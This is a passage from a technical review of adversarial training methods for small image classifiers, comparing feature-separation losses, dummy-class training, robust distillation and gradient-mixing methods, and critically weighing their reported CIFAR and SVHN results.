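In an example with three images of class A, two of class B, and an attacked copy of each, the first clean image of A has one link to its own copy, four to the other two images of A and their copies, and four negative links to the two images of B and their copies.

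The loss uses features scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two feature vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For image i, every linked image j gets a share

s(i, j) = exp(h_i · h_j) / S

where S is the sum of the numerators over all of image i's links. The separability score for image i is the average of log s(i, j) over its positive links, with the weights η₁ and η₂. Training maximises this score.

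The negative links have no separate term because S already contains them. In the example, suppose the first image has a cosine of 0.8 with each of its five positive partners and 0.5 with each of the four images of class B. With both weights set to 1, its score is −2.07. If the cosine with class B falls to 0 and nothing else changes, the score rises to −1.92. Scaling the features to length 1 also removes the loophole in the loss of Mustafa and colleagues, because making the features larger then has no effect.

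In each batch, the method attacks the images with ten steps of PGD, takes the part of the graph that covers them, and minimises

α · (cross-entropy on the attacked images) − β · (separability score)

Li and colleagues could replace the first term with another robust loss, such as TRADES or MART, a variant that pays special attention to misclassified images. These are their results for a ResNet-18:

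| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.27% | 49.44% | 46.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with ATFS | 83.74% | 51.99% | 48.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.64% | 50.55% | 47.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with ATFS | 81.88% | 52.24% | 48.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 83.07% | 53.25% | 47.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART with ATFS | 82.79% | 54.50% | 48.39% |
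| SVHN | PGD | 91.49% | 52.71% | 44.07% |
| SVHN | PGD with ATFS | 89.95% | 58.82% | 45.89% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 89.82% | 56.83% | 48.14% |
| SVHN | TRADES with ATFS | 90.30% | 58.86% | 49.93% |

Adding ATFS to PGD training on CIFAR-10 raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points. The AutoAttack gain is only 0.7 points when ATFS is added to TRADES and 0.5 points when it is added to MART. These two smaller gains could be due to chance, because each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point with 10,000 test images and could also change with a second training run.

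On SVHN, ATFS raises accuracy by 6.1 points under PGD but by only 1.8 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so about 70% of the gain disappears. It also lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The extra loss probably makes the network somewhat more robust but also makes the PGD attack less effective. PGD training with ATFS is less robust on SVHN than TRADES alone, which reaches 48.14% with almost the same clean accuracy.

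The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the differences between class scores in place of cross-entropy, provides similar evidence. On CIFAR-10 it was stronger than PGD against the ordinary PGD-trained network (48.18% accuracy, compared with 49.44% under PGD) but weaker against the ATFS network (53.02%, compared with 51.99%). ATFS evidently changes the relative strength of different attacks, which makes a gain under any one of them hard to interpret.

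### Evidence that separation helped

Li and colleagues varied the weight of the separability score from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by as much as 4.2 points, more than the gain under PGD or AutoAttack in the main comparison, with no obvious drop in clean accuracy. The extra loss affects robustness, but changing its weight changes everything the loss does, including how strongly it ties attacked images to clean ones, so the gain may not come from separability alone.

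Li and colleagues therefore also varied η₁, the weight of the link between an image and its own attacked copy. A slightly higher weight increased robust accuracy, but a much higher one reduced it. They concluded that separating the classes contributes something beyond keeping the image and its copy together. This is reasonable evidence, although a very large weight on any part of a loss can disturb training.

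They also measured boundary thickness, which is roughly the distance one travels across the decision boundary on a straight line between images of different classes. A thicker boundary should make attacks more difficult. The ATFS network has the thickest boundary in the comparison, but thickness tracks robustness poorly:

| Training | Boundary thickness | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.21 | 46.30% |
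| MART | 2.60 | 47.93% |
| TRADES | 3.04 | 47.95% |
| PGD with ATFS | 3.23 | 48.03% |

From MART to ATFS, the boundary gets 24% thicker and accuracy rises by a tenth of a point.

### A larger network and an old baseline

ATFS seems to work much better on WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 44.04% with PGD training to 51.60% with ATFS, but clean accuracy falls from 87.20% to 85.27%.

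The baseline is suspicious, though. The wide network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, lower than the 46.30% of the ResNet-18 in the same paper. Croce and Hein also measured 44.04% when they retested the published network of Mądry and colleagues. The strongest TRADES baseline has exactly the same clean and robust accuracy as the published TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested. So these baselines probably came from existing networks, and Li and colleagues may not have trained them under the same conditions as their own networks.

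Li and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set, while the older network may have trained past its peak. This difference matters because robust overfitting can easily lower robust accuracy by several points. The gains over the stronger baselines are smaller, at 0.3 to 1.0 points for TRADES, depending on its setting, and 1.0 points for MART.

### Attacking the features

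In ATFS, the attack targets the class scores, and the loss then corrects the features. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) directs the attack at the features instead.

They first disputed the argument of Yang and colleagues that separated images rule out an intrinsic trade-off. They pointed out that separation doesn't guarantee that a new image will be closer to its own class than to another. To guarantee this, they introduced a condition called alignment, which requires the largest distance within any class to be smaller than the smallest distance between classes. On aligned data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is always right.

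CIFAR-10 images are far from aligned. When the distance between two images is measured as the largest difference in any colour value, the smallest distance between classes is 0.211 and the largest distance within a class is 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier gets about 82% of the test images wrong. (The paper's table labels these figures as accuracies, but the text and the 95% for CIFAR-100 only make sense if they are error rates.) Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is intrinsic to the images after all. This conclusion goes too far, because the result covers one simple classifier with one measure of distance, and deep networks do much better on the same images.

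Their training method, AFA, compares an attacked image with a batch of clean images. For an attacked image with features z′, the loss is

−(1/|P|) · Σ over p in P of log( exp(z′ · z_p / τ) / Σ over a of exp(z′ · z_a / τ) )

P contains the clean images of the same class, a runs over all the clean images, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar features. The attacker changes the image to maximize this loss, which moves the image's features away from its own class and towards others. Training then adjusts the feature extractor to move them back towards their own class. A second term with half the weight applies a similar loss to clean images only.

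Park and colleagues train the feature extractor this way for 400 epochs. They then freeze it and train only the linear output layer, using ordinary adversarial training for 5 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100.

They measured distances between the features of training and test images in ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. For each network, the table gives the smallest distance between classes and the largest distance within one:

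| Training | Between classes, clean | Between classes, attacked | Within a class, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.94 | 23.5 | 0% |
| Contrastive loss on clean images only | 3.55 | 1.45 | 19.8 | 0.02% |
| PGD | 0.97 | 1.48 | 22.7 | 38.15% |
| TRADES | 1.52 | 1.46 | 22.7 | 40.03% |
| AFA | 3.67 | 3.26 | 18.1 | 52.05% |

AFA has the largest separation and the highest robust accuracy. But the network in the second row separates clean images almost as well, and AutoAttack fools it on virtually every image. This is a serious problem for the idea that separation on clean images causes robustness. Testing with PGD alone would have been misleading, because the network still classified 17.9% of images correctly under that attack.

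Separation on attacked images predicts robust accuracy little better in the middle of the table. It is almost the same in the second, third and fourth rows, though their robust accuracies are 0.02%, 38.15% and 40.03%. These distances depend on the most extreme pairs of images, so a few outliers may determine them. Even in the AFA network, the largest distance within a class is about five times the smallest distance between classes, so the network is far from alignment.

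### How far to trust the AFA results

On CIFAR-10, the AFA network has 91.01% clean accuracy, 1.86 points below the ordinary network, while the PGD-trained network has 83.77%. On CIFAR-100, AFA reaches 66.14% clean accuracy and 19.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.69% and 14.57% for PGD training. If these results hold up, AFA avoids most of the clean-accuracy loss from PGD training on CIFAR-10 without a larger network.

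One reason for caution about AFA's advantage over PGD training is that its size depends on the baseline. The PGD-trained ResNet-18s of Park and colleagues and of Li and colleagues have nearly the same clean accuracy and nearly the same accuracy under 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, one scores 38.15% and the other 46.30%, and the reason for this gap is unclear. AFA's advantage is 13.9 points over the weaker baseline and only 5.8 over the stronger one.

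The AFA network also trained for longer, 400 epochs compared with 76 for the PGD and TRADES networks, and used three versions of each image. A closer comparison is with a network that kept the two-stage training but replaced the AFA loss with a contrastive loss on attacked images alone. It had 87.6% clean accuracy and 43.04% accuracy under PGD, compared with 91.01% and 57.77% for AFA. The choice of loss therefore matters a great deal, at least under PGD.

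AFA's robust accuracy rose slightly when Park and colleagues gave PGD more steps. A longer attack should be at least as strong as a shorter one, so this suggests that PGD was not working properly on the AFA network. Their adaptive attack, which maximises the AFA loss, fooled the network on 28.99% of images, compared with 42.23% for ordinary PGD. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one adds very little evidence of robustness, though Park and colleagues count it in AFA's favour.

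The most demanding comparison used a wide network, WRN-28-10, and a million synthetic training images. The baseline was a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues that had led a public ranking of robust models. It reached 90.91% clean accuracy and 63.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the AFA loss raised clean accuracy to 91.79% but did not improve robustness, with 62.94% accuracy under AutoAttack.

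### A block of features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, separate the classes without using any attacked images. They divide the last-layer features into equal blocks, one for each class, and penalise any activity outside the correct block:

(1/|O_y|) · Σ over j in O_y of h_j²

O_y is the set of features that don't belong to class y. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the method suppresses the remaining 12. Five features per class are enough for clean classification, as accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.69% with the penalty and 74.46% without it.

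Samanta and colleagues present the blocks as an alternative to the simplex, though the two arrange the class centres in similar ways. Centres in separate blocks are at right angles to each other, and if they also have equal lengths, subtracting their average turns them into an exact simplex. Unlike the simplex, the blocks tie each class to particular features and leave room for variation within the class. They also prevent cars and trucks from sharing a feature for wheels, the kind of evidence that Wei and colleagues consider useful for robustness.

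The main theorem assumes that the features h of a clean image lie entirely within the block of its class y, and that the output weights w_k of each class lie within that class's block. A change δ in the features then can't make class k win as long as

‖δ‖ < (w_y · h) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

This resembles the formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues, but without the Lipschitz constant, because δ is a change in the features, not the image. If the weights have length 1 and h has length 10 and points along w_y, the safe radius is 7.1. If the feature extractor can magnify a change in the image a hundredfold, this guarantees safety only for image changes of length up to 0.07, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes of length up to 1.74.

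The experiments are consistent with this reading. On CIFAR-100, CCAR raised the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them from 0.77 to 2.44. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it also made the clusters more compact. The CCAR network there did better than an ordinary one on images with random noise and under a one-step attack, but only about as well under 20-step PGD, the strongest attack in these tests. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't resist iterative attacks.

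The penalty did help with wrong labels. When 90% of the labels were wrong, a linear classifier reached 74.21% accuracy on CIFAR-100 if trained on CCAR features and 52.74% if trained on ordinary features. Well-separated features can evidently protect against bad labels or random noise without protecting against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to the input.

Fixed simplex centres have also been used for 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) fix the output weights at the corners of a simplex and let training rotate the whole arrangement. They added the rotation because some classes have far fewer examples than others, and some, such as desks and tables, have nearly the same shape. On ModelNet40, which has 40 classes of objects, they report that one network's accuracy under attack rose from 27.2%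 to 80.9%. Attackers can add, delete or move points in a point cloud, so this figure isn't comparable with robust accuracy on images. A gain this large should also be retested with attacks designed against the fixed output layer.

### Is separation the cause?

To show that separation causes robustness, an experiment would have to keep the network and the training effort fixed, increase the separation, and find a gain under strong attacks that a different extra loss does not produce, and none of these studies does all of this.

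CCAR comes close to the first part, since it adds one penalty to an ordinary network and greatly increases the separation between classes, but it found no clear gain under PGD. The network that Park and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss on clean images is stronger evidence of the same kind. Together, these results make it very unlikely that separating clean images is sufficient for robustness.

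With adversarial training, ATFS and AFA increase both separation and robustness, but their losses also pull attacked images towards clean ones. TRADES similarly pulls the network's outputs for attacked images towards those for clean images, but has no term that separates classes. On CIFAR-10, TRADES (47.95%) is almost as robust under AutoAttack as PGD training with ATFS (48.03%). ATFS has 2.1 points more clean accuracy, which may be a benefit of keeping the classes apart.

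The extra loss could also help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Bai and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the scores of related classes together, and it too produced small gains in clean and robust accuracy. This makes it hard to credit the gains from ATFS to pushing classes apart. A good test would compare ATFS with an equally carefully tuned version that keeps only the links between each image and its attacked copy, using AutoAttack over several training runs.

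### Do small networks benefit more?

If poor separation were the main reason that small networks lose so much accuracy, these losses should help small networks most. The reported gains in robust accuracy, in percentage points, don't show this:

| Comparison | ResNet-18 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ATFS added to PGD training (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) | 1.7 | 7.6 (WRN-34-10) |
| ATFS added to TRADES (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.0 (WRN-34-10) |
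| ATFS added to MART (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) | 0.5 | 1.0 (WRN-34-10) |
| AFA compared with TRADES (CIFAR-100, PGD) | 1.7 | 12.4 (ResNet-50) |

The 7.6 points probably reflect the weak baseline, and the last row was tested only with PGD. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by less than a point, from 28.25% to 28.92%, but raised that of AFA by more than 11 points, from 29.97% to 41.28%. Park and colleagues take this to mean that extra capacity helps a network align its features on a complex dataset. If they are right, these losses need spare capacity to work well and can't replace it.

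All of these comparisons use networks no smaller than a ResNet-18. The smallest CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues has hundreds of times fewer parameters and already fits its training images poorly under attack. A loss that also requires well-separated classes would give such a network another constraint to satisfy.

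## Training targets that ask less of a small network

Some methods change what adversarial training requires of the network, often by relaxing it, instead of pushing the classes apart. The method with the strongest published results puts attacked images in separate classes, but it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training in a later test. Learning from a well-chosen larger network looks more promising because it can apparently raise both clean and robust accuracy without adding parameters.

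### A second class for attacked images

Adversarial training requires a network to give an image and its attacked copy the same label. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this requirement is too strict. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with four robust methods and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, the attack fooled either all four networks or none. Up to 40% of the attacked images fooled all four. Since the failures hardly depended on the method, Wang and colleagues attribute them to the training target that all the methods share.

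But the four networks also had the same architecture and training images, so a limit of the ResNet-18 or a lack of data could produce the same overlap.

Their method, DUCAT, gives each class y a second output, a dummy class y*. A clean image has its real class as the main target and the dummy class as a secondary one, and an attacked image x′ has the reverse. The loss is

−α · [β₁ · log p(y | x) + (1 − β₁) · log p(y* | x)] − (1 − α) · [β₂ · log p(y* | x′) + (1 − β₂) · log p(y | x′)]

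where p is the probability that the network gives a class, α sets the weight of clean images, and β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each kind of image belongs to its main target. At test time, the classifier merges each dummy class with its real one. If an attacked car gets 50% for "dummy car", 30% for "truck" and 20% for "car", the answer is "car".

For ten classes, the extra outputs add only about 5,000 weights to a ResNet-18's 11 million, so they hardly change its capacity. Wang and colleagues also tried putting clean and attacked images in completely separate classes. That network did very well under PGD, but its accuracy fell sharply under AutoAttack, so they kept the secondary targets.

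The published AutoAttack results for DUCAT were far better than those of ordinary adversarial training. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, then tested three versions with an attack designed for such defences:

| Dataset and training | Clean, without → with dummy classes | AutoAttack, without dummy classes | AutoAttack, with | Re-test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
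| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.92% → 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% → 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 83.42% → 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.56% → 70.71% | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |

Consistency training, an older method, crops or flips an image in different ways, attacks each version, and encourages the network to make similar predictions for them. The re-test left out TRADES, with which dummy classes had lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.6.

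AutoAttack overestimated the robustness because it is designed to move an image away from its real class. Often the easiest way is to move it into the matching dummy class, which the merging step then turns back into a correct answer. The new test searches for images that the classifier still gets wrong after merging.

In every row, the network with dummy classes is less robust than the same kind of network without them. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, dummy classes raise clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lower robust accuracy by about 17 points. Wang and colleagues summarise the trade-off by averaging the two accuracies. With the new result, that average falls from 73.7% to 59.2%, below the 64.8% of plain PGD training.

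Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a similar balance (91.31% clean accuracy, 26.53% under PGD) when trained using TRADES with a low weight on robustness. Dummy classes therefore seem to shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and to provide no evidence that a small network can avoid the trade-off.

### Soft labels from a larger network

In robust distillation, a small network (the student) trains on attacked images, and the probabilities from a second, usually larger network (the teacher) replace the usual label. The basic loss is

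−Σ t_k · log s_k(x′), summed over all classes k

where t_k is the teacher's probability for class k and s_k(x′) is the student's probability for it on the attacked image.

Training on a teacher's probabilities can require a much smaller change from the student than training on an ordinary label. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's lead is s − t, where s and t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that class. Suppose the student gives the correct class 50% on a difficult image. An ordinary label of 100% produces a gradient of −0.5, a teacher at 60% produces −0.1, and a teacher at 50% produces zero. The soft labels in the theorem of Wei and colleagues also set a target below 100% for the correct class.

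Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, compared five distillation methods with the same two robust teachers. One teacher gave very confident answers on difficult training images, and the other gave uncertain ones. These are the students' accuracies at the end of training:

| Distillation method | Clean, confident teacher | AutoAttack, confident teacher | Clean, uncertain teacher | AutoAttack, uncertain teacher |
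|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.26% | 40.07% | 85.26% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 84.41% | 40.49% | 84.83% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 84.37% | 38.40% | 84.44% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 84.10% | 40.51% | 85.69% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 84.50% | 43.91% | 85.26% | 52.73% |

Changing the teacher made an average difference of 9.9 points under AutoAttack, while the best and worst methods with the same teacher differed by at most 5.5 points.

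The students were probably ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, as in Lee and Chung's other experiments. If so, a rough baseline is the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues, with 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Compared with that baseline, the uncertain teacher raises clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.9 to 6.0 points. The confident teacher also raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 2.8 to 8.3 points. Part of that drop comes from the comparison, because the baseline network was saved at its peak and the students had trained past theirs.

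### Why a more robust teacher can make a worse student

Lee and Chung found that teachers with higher accuracy under AutoAttack tended to produce less robust students. They trace this to training images that a given architecture can't learn robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six robust methods and ten random starting points, and saved each one at its peak robust accuracy. They then counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks got wrong, and those that all 60 got right:

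| Architecture | All 60 wrong | Share of the training set | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for devices with little computing power. The number of shared failures falls steeply as network size increases. This makes it less likely that the training target alone causes the shared failures of Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18s, although those failures were on test images.

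Lee and Chung call the images in the second column unlearnable, which is too strong if taken literally, because Su and colleagues' ResNet-18s eventually classified every attacked training image correctly. According to Lee and Chung, small networks can do this only by memorising accidental details, because they can't represent the features that would carry over to new images.

Their theory shows how such memorisation could harm a student. Each input has several patches. One contains a feature that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. In most training inputs this feature is u, and in a few it is v. The student is a two-layer network that can respond to u but not to v. Both teachers are robust and recognise u, but only one recognises v.

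With either teacher, the student soon learns u, and the inputs that contain it contribute almost nothing more to the gradient. For inputs with v, the teacher that recognises v still sets a target close to 100%, which the student can approach only by memorising the noise in those inputs. An attacker can then add the memorised patterns to new inputs. Lee and Chung prove that this leaves the robust error at about 50% or more, even on new inputs that contain u. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way, because its labels are always 100%. The teacher that doesn't recognise v gives both classes 50% on inputs with v, so the student has little reason to memorise them, and its robust error approaches zero.

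The proof assumes that the student can't respond to v, so it doesn't show that a small network would have this weakness. It also requires each input to have at least on the order of n² values, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that is about 2.5 billion values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

Lee and Chung found the same pattern with real images. They built training sets from the CIFAR-10 images that all their networks could learn, then replaced up to 20% of them with images that none could. As this share grew, ResNet-18s trained on ordinary labels or with a confident teacher did worse on attacked test images. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, so the student apparently did not fit some of the difficult images.

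Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities across classes, and the two teachers in the table of distillation methods differ greatly in their entropy on the difficult images. Assuming natural logarithms, the confident teacher's value of 0.059 corresponds to about 99% on a single class. The uncertain teacher's 1.882 corresponds to about 46% on one class, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. Across many public robust networks, the teacher's entropy on these images predicted the student's robust accuracy well.

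A teacher with high entropy on difficult images may also be less confident on all the others, so the benefit might come from softer labels in general. Softening a confident teacher's outputs only on the difficult images would test whether those images account for the benefit. Robust overfitting explains only part of the difference between the two teachers. Students of the confident teacher were already about six points behind under PGD at their peak, and then lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy, compared with 0.5 for students of the other teacher.

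### Guidance from clean training

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, suggested that the trade-off arises because networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are too small to learn both the features that help on clean images and those needed under attack. They started from Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes are well separated in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their table of earlier methods, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points on MNIST but by 6 to 12 points on CIFAR-10. They concluded that CIFAR-10 is too complex for the usual networks.

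This comparison is weak evidence about network size because it changes the dataset. The CIFAR-10 baseline with the smallest loss (87.3% clean accuracy) also appears to be Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which has about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-18.

Hou and colleagues' method prioritizes clean accuracy. It trains a ResNet on clean images, then adjusts all its layers using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Their attack limits the total change to an image and makes larger changes to the colour values that most affect the loss, whereas PGD moves every value by the same step. They report a large gain in robustness without losing clean accuracy. This would be evidence against their own hypothesis if the network became as robust as one trained adversarially from the start. If it was less robust than that, it would only be at a different point on the trade-off.

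Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that some features are hard to learn through adversarial training, and that a clean-trained network can help. In their model, each class has two features. Both appear in 60% of its images, only the first in 20%, and only the second in 20%. They ask whether learning the second feature lowers the training error once the network has learned the first.

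Learning the second feature always helps in clean training. The images that have only that feature go from wrong to right, which lowers the average error by 0.2. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature still contains traces of other features, which give the attacker more to exploit. Zhou and Pei measure the error as one minus the correct class's probability under attack. With the values in their example, learning the second feature lowers the average error by 0.04 through the images that have only that feature, but raises it by 0.19 through the images that have both. Training therefore does not push the network to start learning it.

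By the same formula, the error would fall by 0.12 if further training could make the second feature as clean as the first. But the first step towards that increases the error. This is an obstacle in training, and the formula doesn't include network size. The model is much simpler than a real network, and the values were chosen for the example.

Zhou and Pei use this idea to explain a difference between earlier methods. Some, such as LTD, use a clean-trained network's predictions as labels, while ARD, IAD and RSLAD instead copy a larger robust network. According to Zhou and Pei, good labels must be both correct guides and easy enough to learn. A clean-trained network can provide the guidance, but its predictions need adjusting before a robust network can learn them. Their method, built on this principle, improved clean and robust accuracy in tests on several networks and datasets.

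The uncertain teacher in Lee and Chung's comparison was itself an LTD network, trained on softened predictions from a clean-trained network. Its success as a teacher is consistent with Zhou and Pei's account, but it is only one example.

### When clean and robust training conflict

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the conflict between clean and robust training within a single network. *Robust Alignment* focuses on training images near a decision boundary, defined as those the network misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, cutting the attack budget for these images to a tenth or to zero barely changed a ResNet-18's robust accuracy, and a suitable small budget improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

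The method therefore uses a weaker attack on images near the boundary. It also makes two randomly altered versions of each image, attacks both, and mixes the results. The network's prediction for this mixture should match its predictions for the two unattacked versions, averaged in the same proportions. For example, if the unattacked versions get 70% and 90% for "car", an equal mixture of the attacked versions should get 80%. The network's outputs should therefore change gradually as the image changes, even though the final answer stays the same.

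| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18 | *Robust Alignment* | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WRN-28-10 | PGD | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | Consistency training | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| WRN-28-10 | *Robust Alignment* | 87.54% | 51.76% |

These CIFAR-10 results are averages of three runs. On the ResNet-18, the method gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy over PGD training. It beats consistency training by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results vary between runs.

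*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) updates the network's weights with a combination of three gradients. For each batch, it computes one from the clean images, one from the attacked images, and one from the attacked images after shifting the weights slightly in a harmful direction. Training on the third gradient alone is an established method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures how the correct class's lead changes on the attacked images, and undoes the step. It then combines the three gradients in the proportions that should improve these leads most.

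The proportions must sum to 1 but can be negative. A setting R limits how far they can move from one third each. The clean gradient's share can fall to about −0.12 with R = 0.8 and to about −0.53 with R = 1.2. Ye and colleagues found that this share soon became negative in almost every batch.

The combined update usually still points partly in the clean direction, even when the clean gradient's share is negative. Suppose the other two gradients each contain half of the clean gradient. With shares of −0.12, 0.56 and 0.56, the total clean component is −0.12 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.44, so ExGrad has reduced the emphasis on clean images but not reversed it.

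The CIFAR-10 results cover a network with about 6 million parameters (WRN-28-4) and one with about 46 million (WRN-34-10):

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | PGD | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| WRN-28-4 | AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| WRN-28-4 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| WRN-28-4 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |
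| WRN-34-10 | PGD | 85.74% | 55.21% | 51.84% |
| WRN-34-10 | AWP | 86.13% | 58.52% | 53.51% |
| WRN-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 85.30% | 58.97% | 53.98% |
| WRN-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 83.27% | 61.21% | 51.00% |

Most of the improvement in robustness over PGD training comes from AWP. On the small network, ExGrad with R = 0.8 adds 1.1 points of clean accuracy to AWP and almost no robustness. On the large network, it adds half a point of robust accuracy but loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Raising R to 1.2 improves the PGD results on both networks but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack, so the extra robustness under PGD is misleading. The clearest gain over AWP is on CIFAR-100, where the small network with R = 0.8 gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

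### What a gain at fixed size can prove

If a new training method raises both the clean and robust accuracy of a network, the old method had not reached the limit of what that network can represent. Replacing PGD training with ExGrad raised the small WRN-28-4's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 2.1, so limited capacity did not cause all of its original loss in accuracy. Distillation from the uncertain teacher seems to give larger gains, though the baseline comes from another paper. The best distilled student has higher robust accuracy than the PGD-trained WRN-28-10 (52.73% compared with 50.96%), which has about three times as many parameters as a ResNet-18.

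These gains recover only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training reaches 93.02%, about ten points more than the PGD-trained one, and the best distilled student recovers less than three of those points. The remaining gap could come from network size, too little data, imperfect training or an unavoidable conflict in the images.

If a better training method could make up for small size, the gap between small and large networks should shrink. These are the larger network's leads on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

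| Networks | Training | Lead in clean accuracy | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 | PGD | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 | *Robust Alignment* | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| WRN-28-4 and WRN-34-10 | PGD | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| WRN-28-4 and WRN-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Both methods narrow the gap in clean accuracy somewhat, but most of the larger networks' lead in robust accuracy remains.
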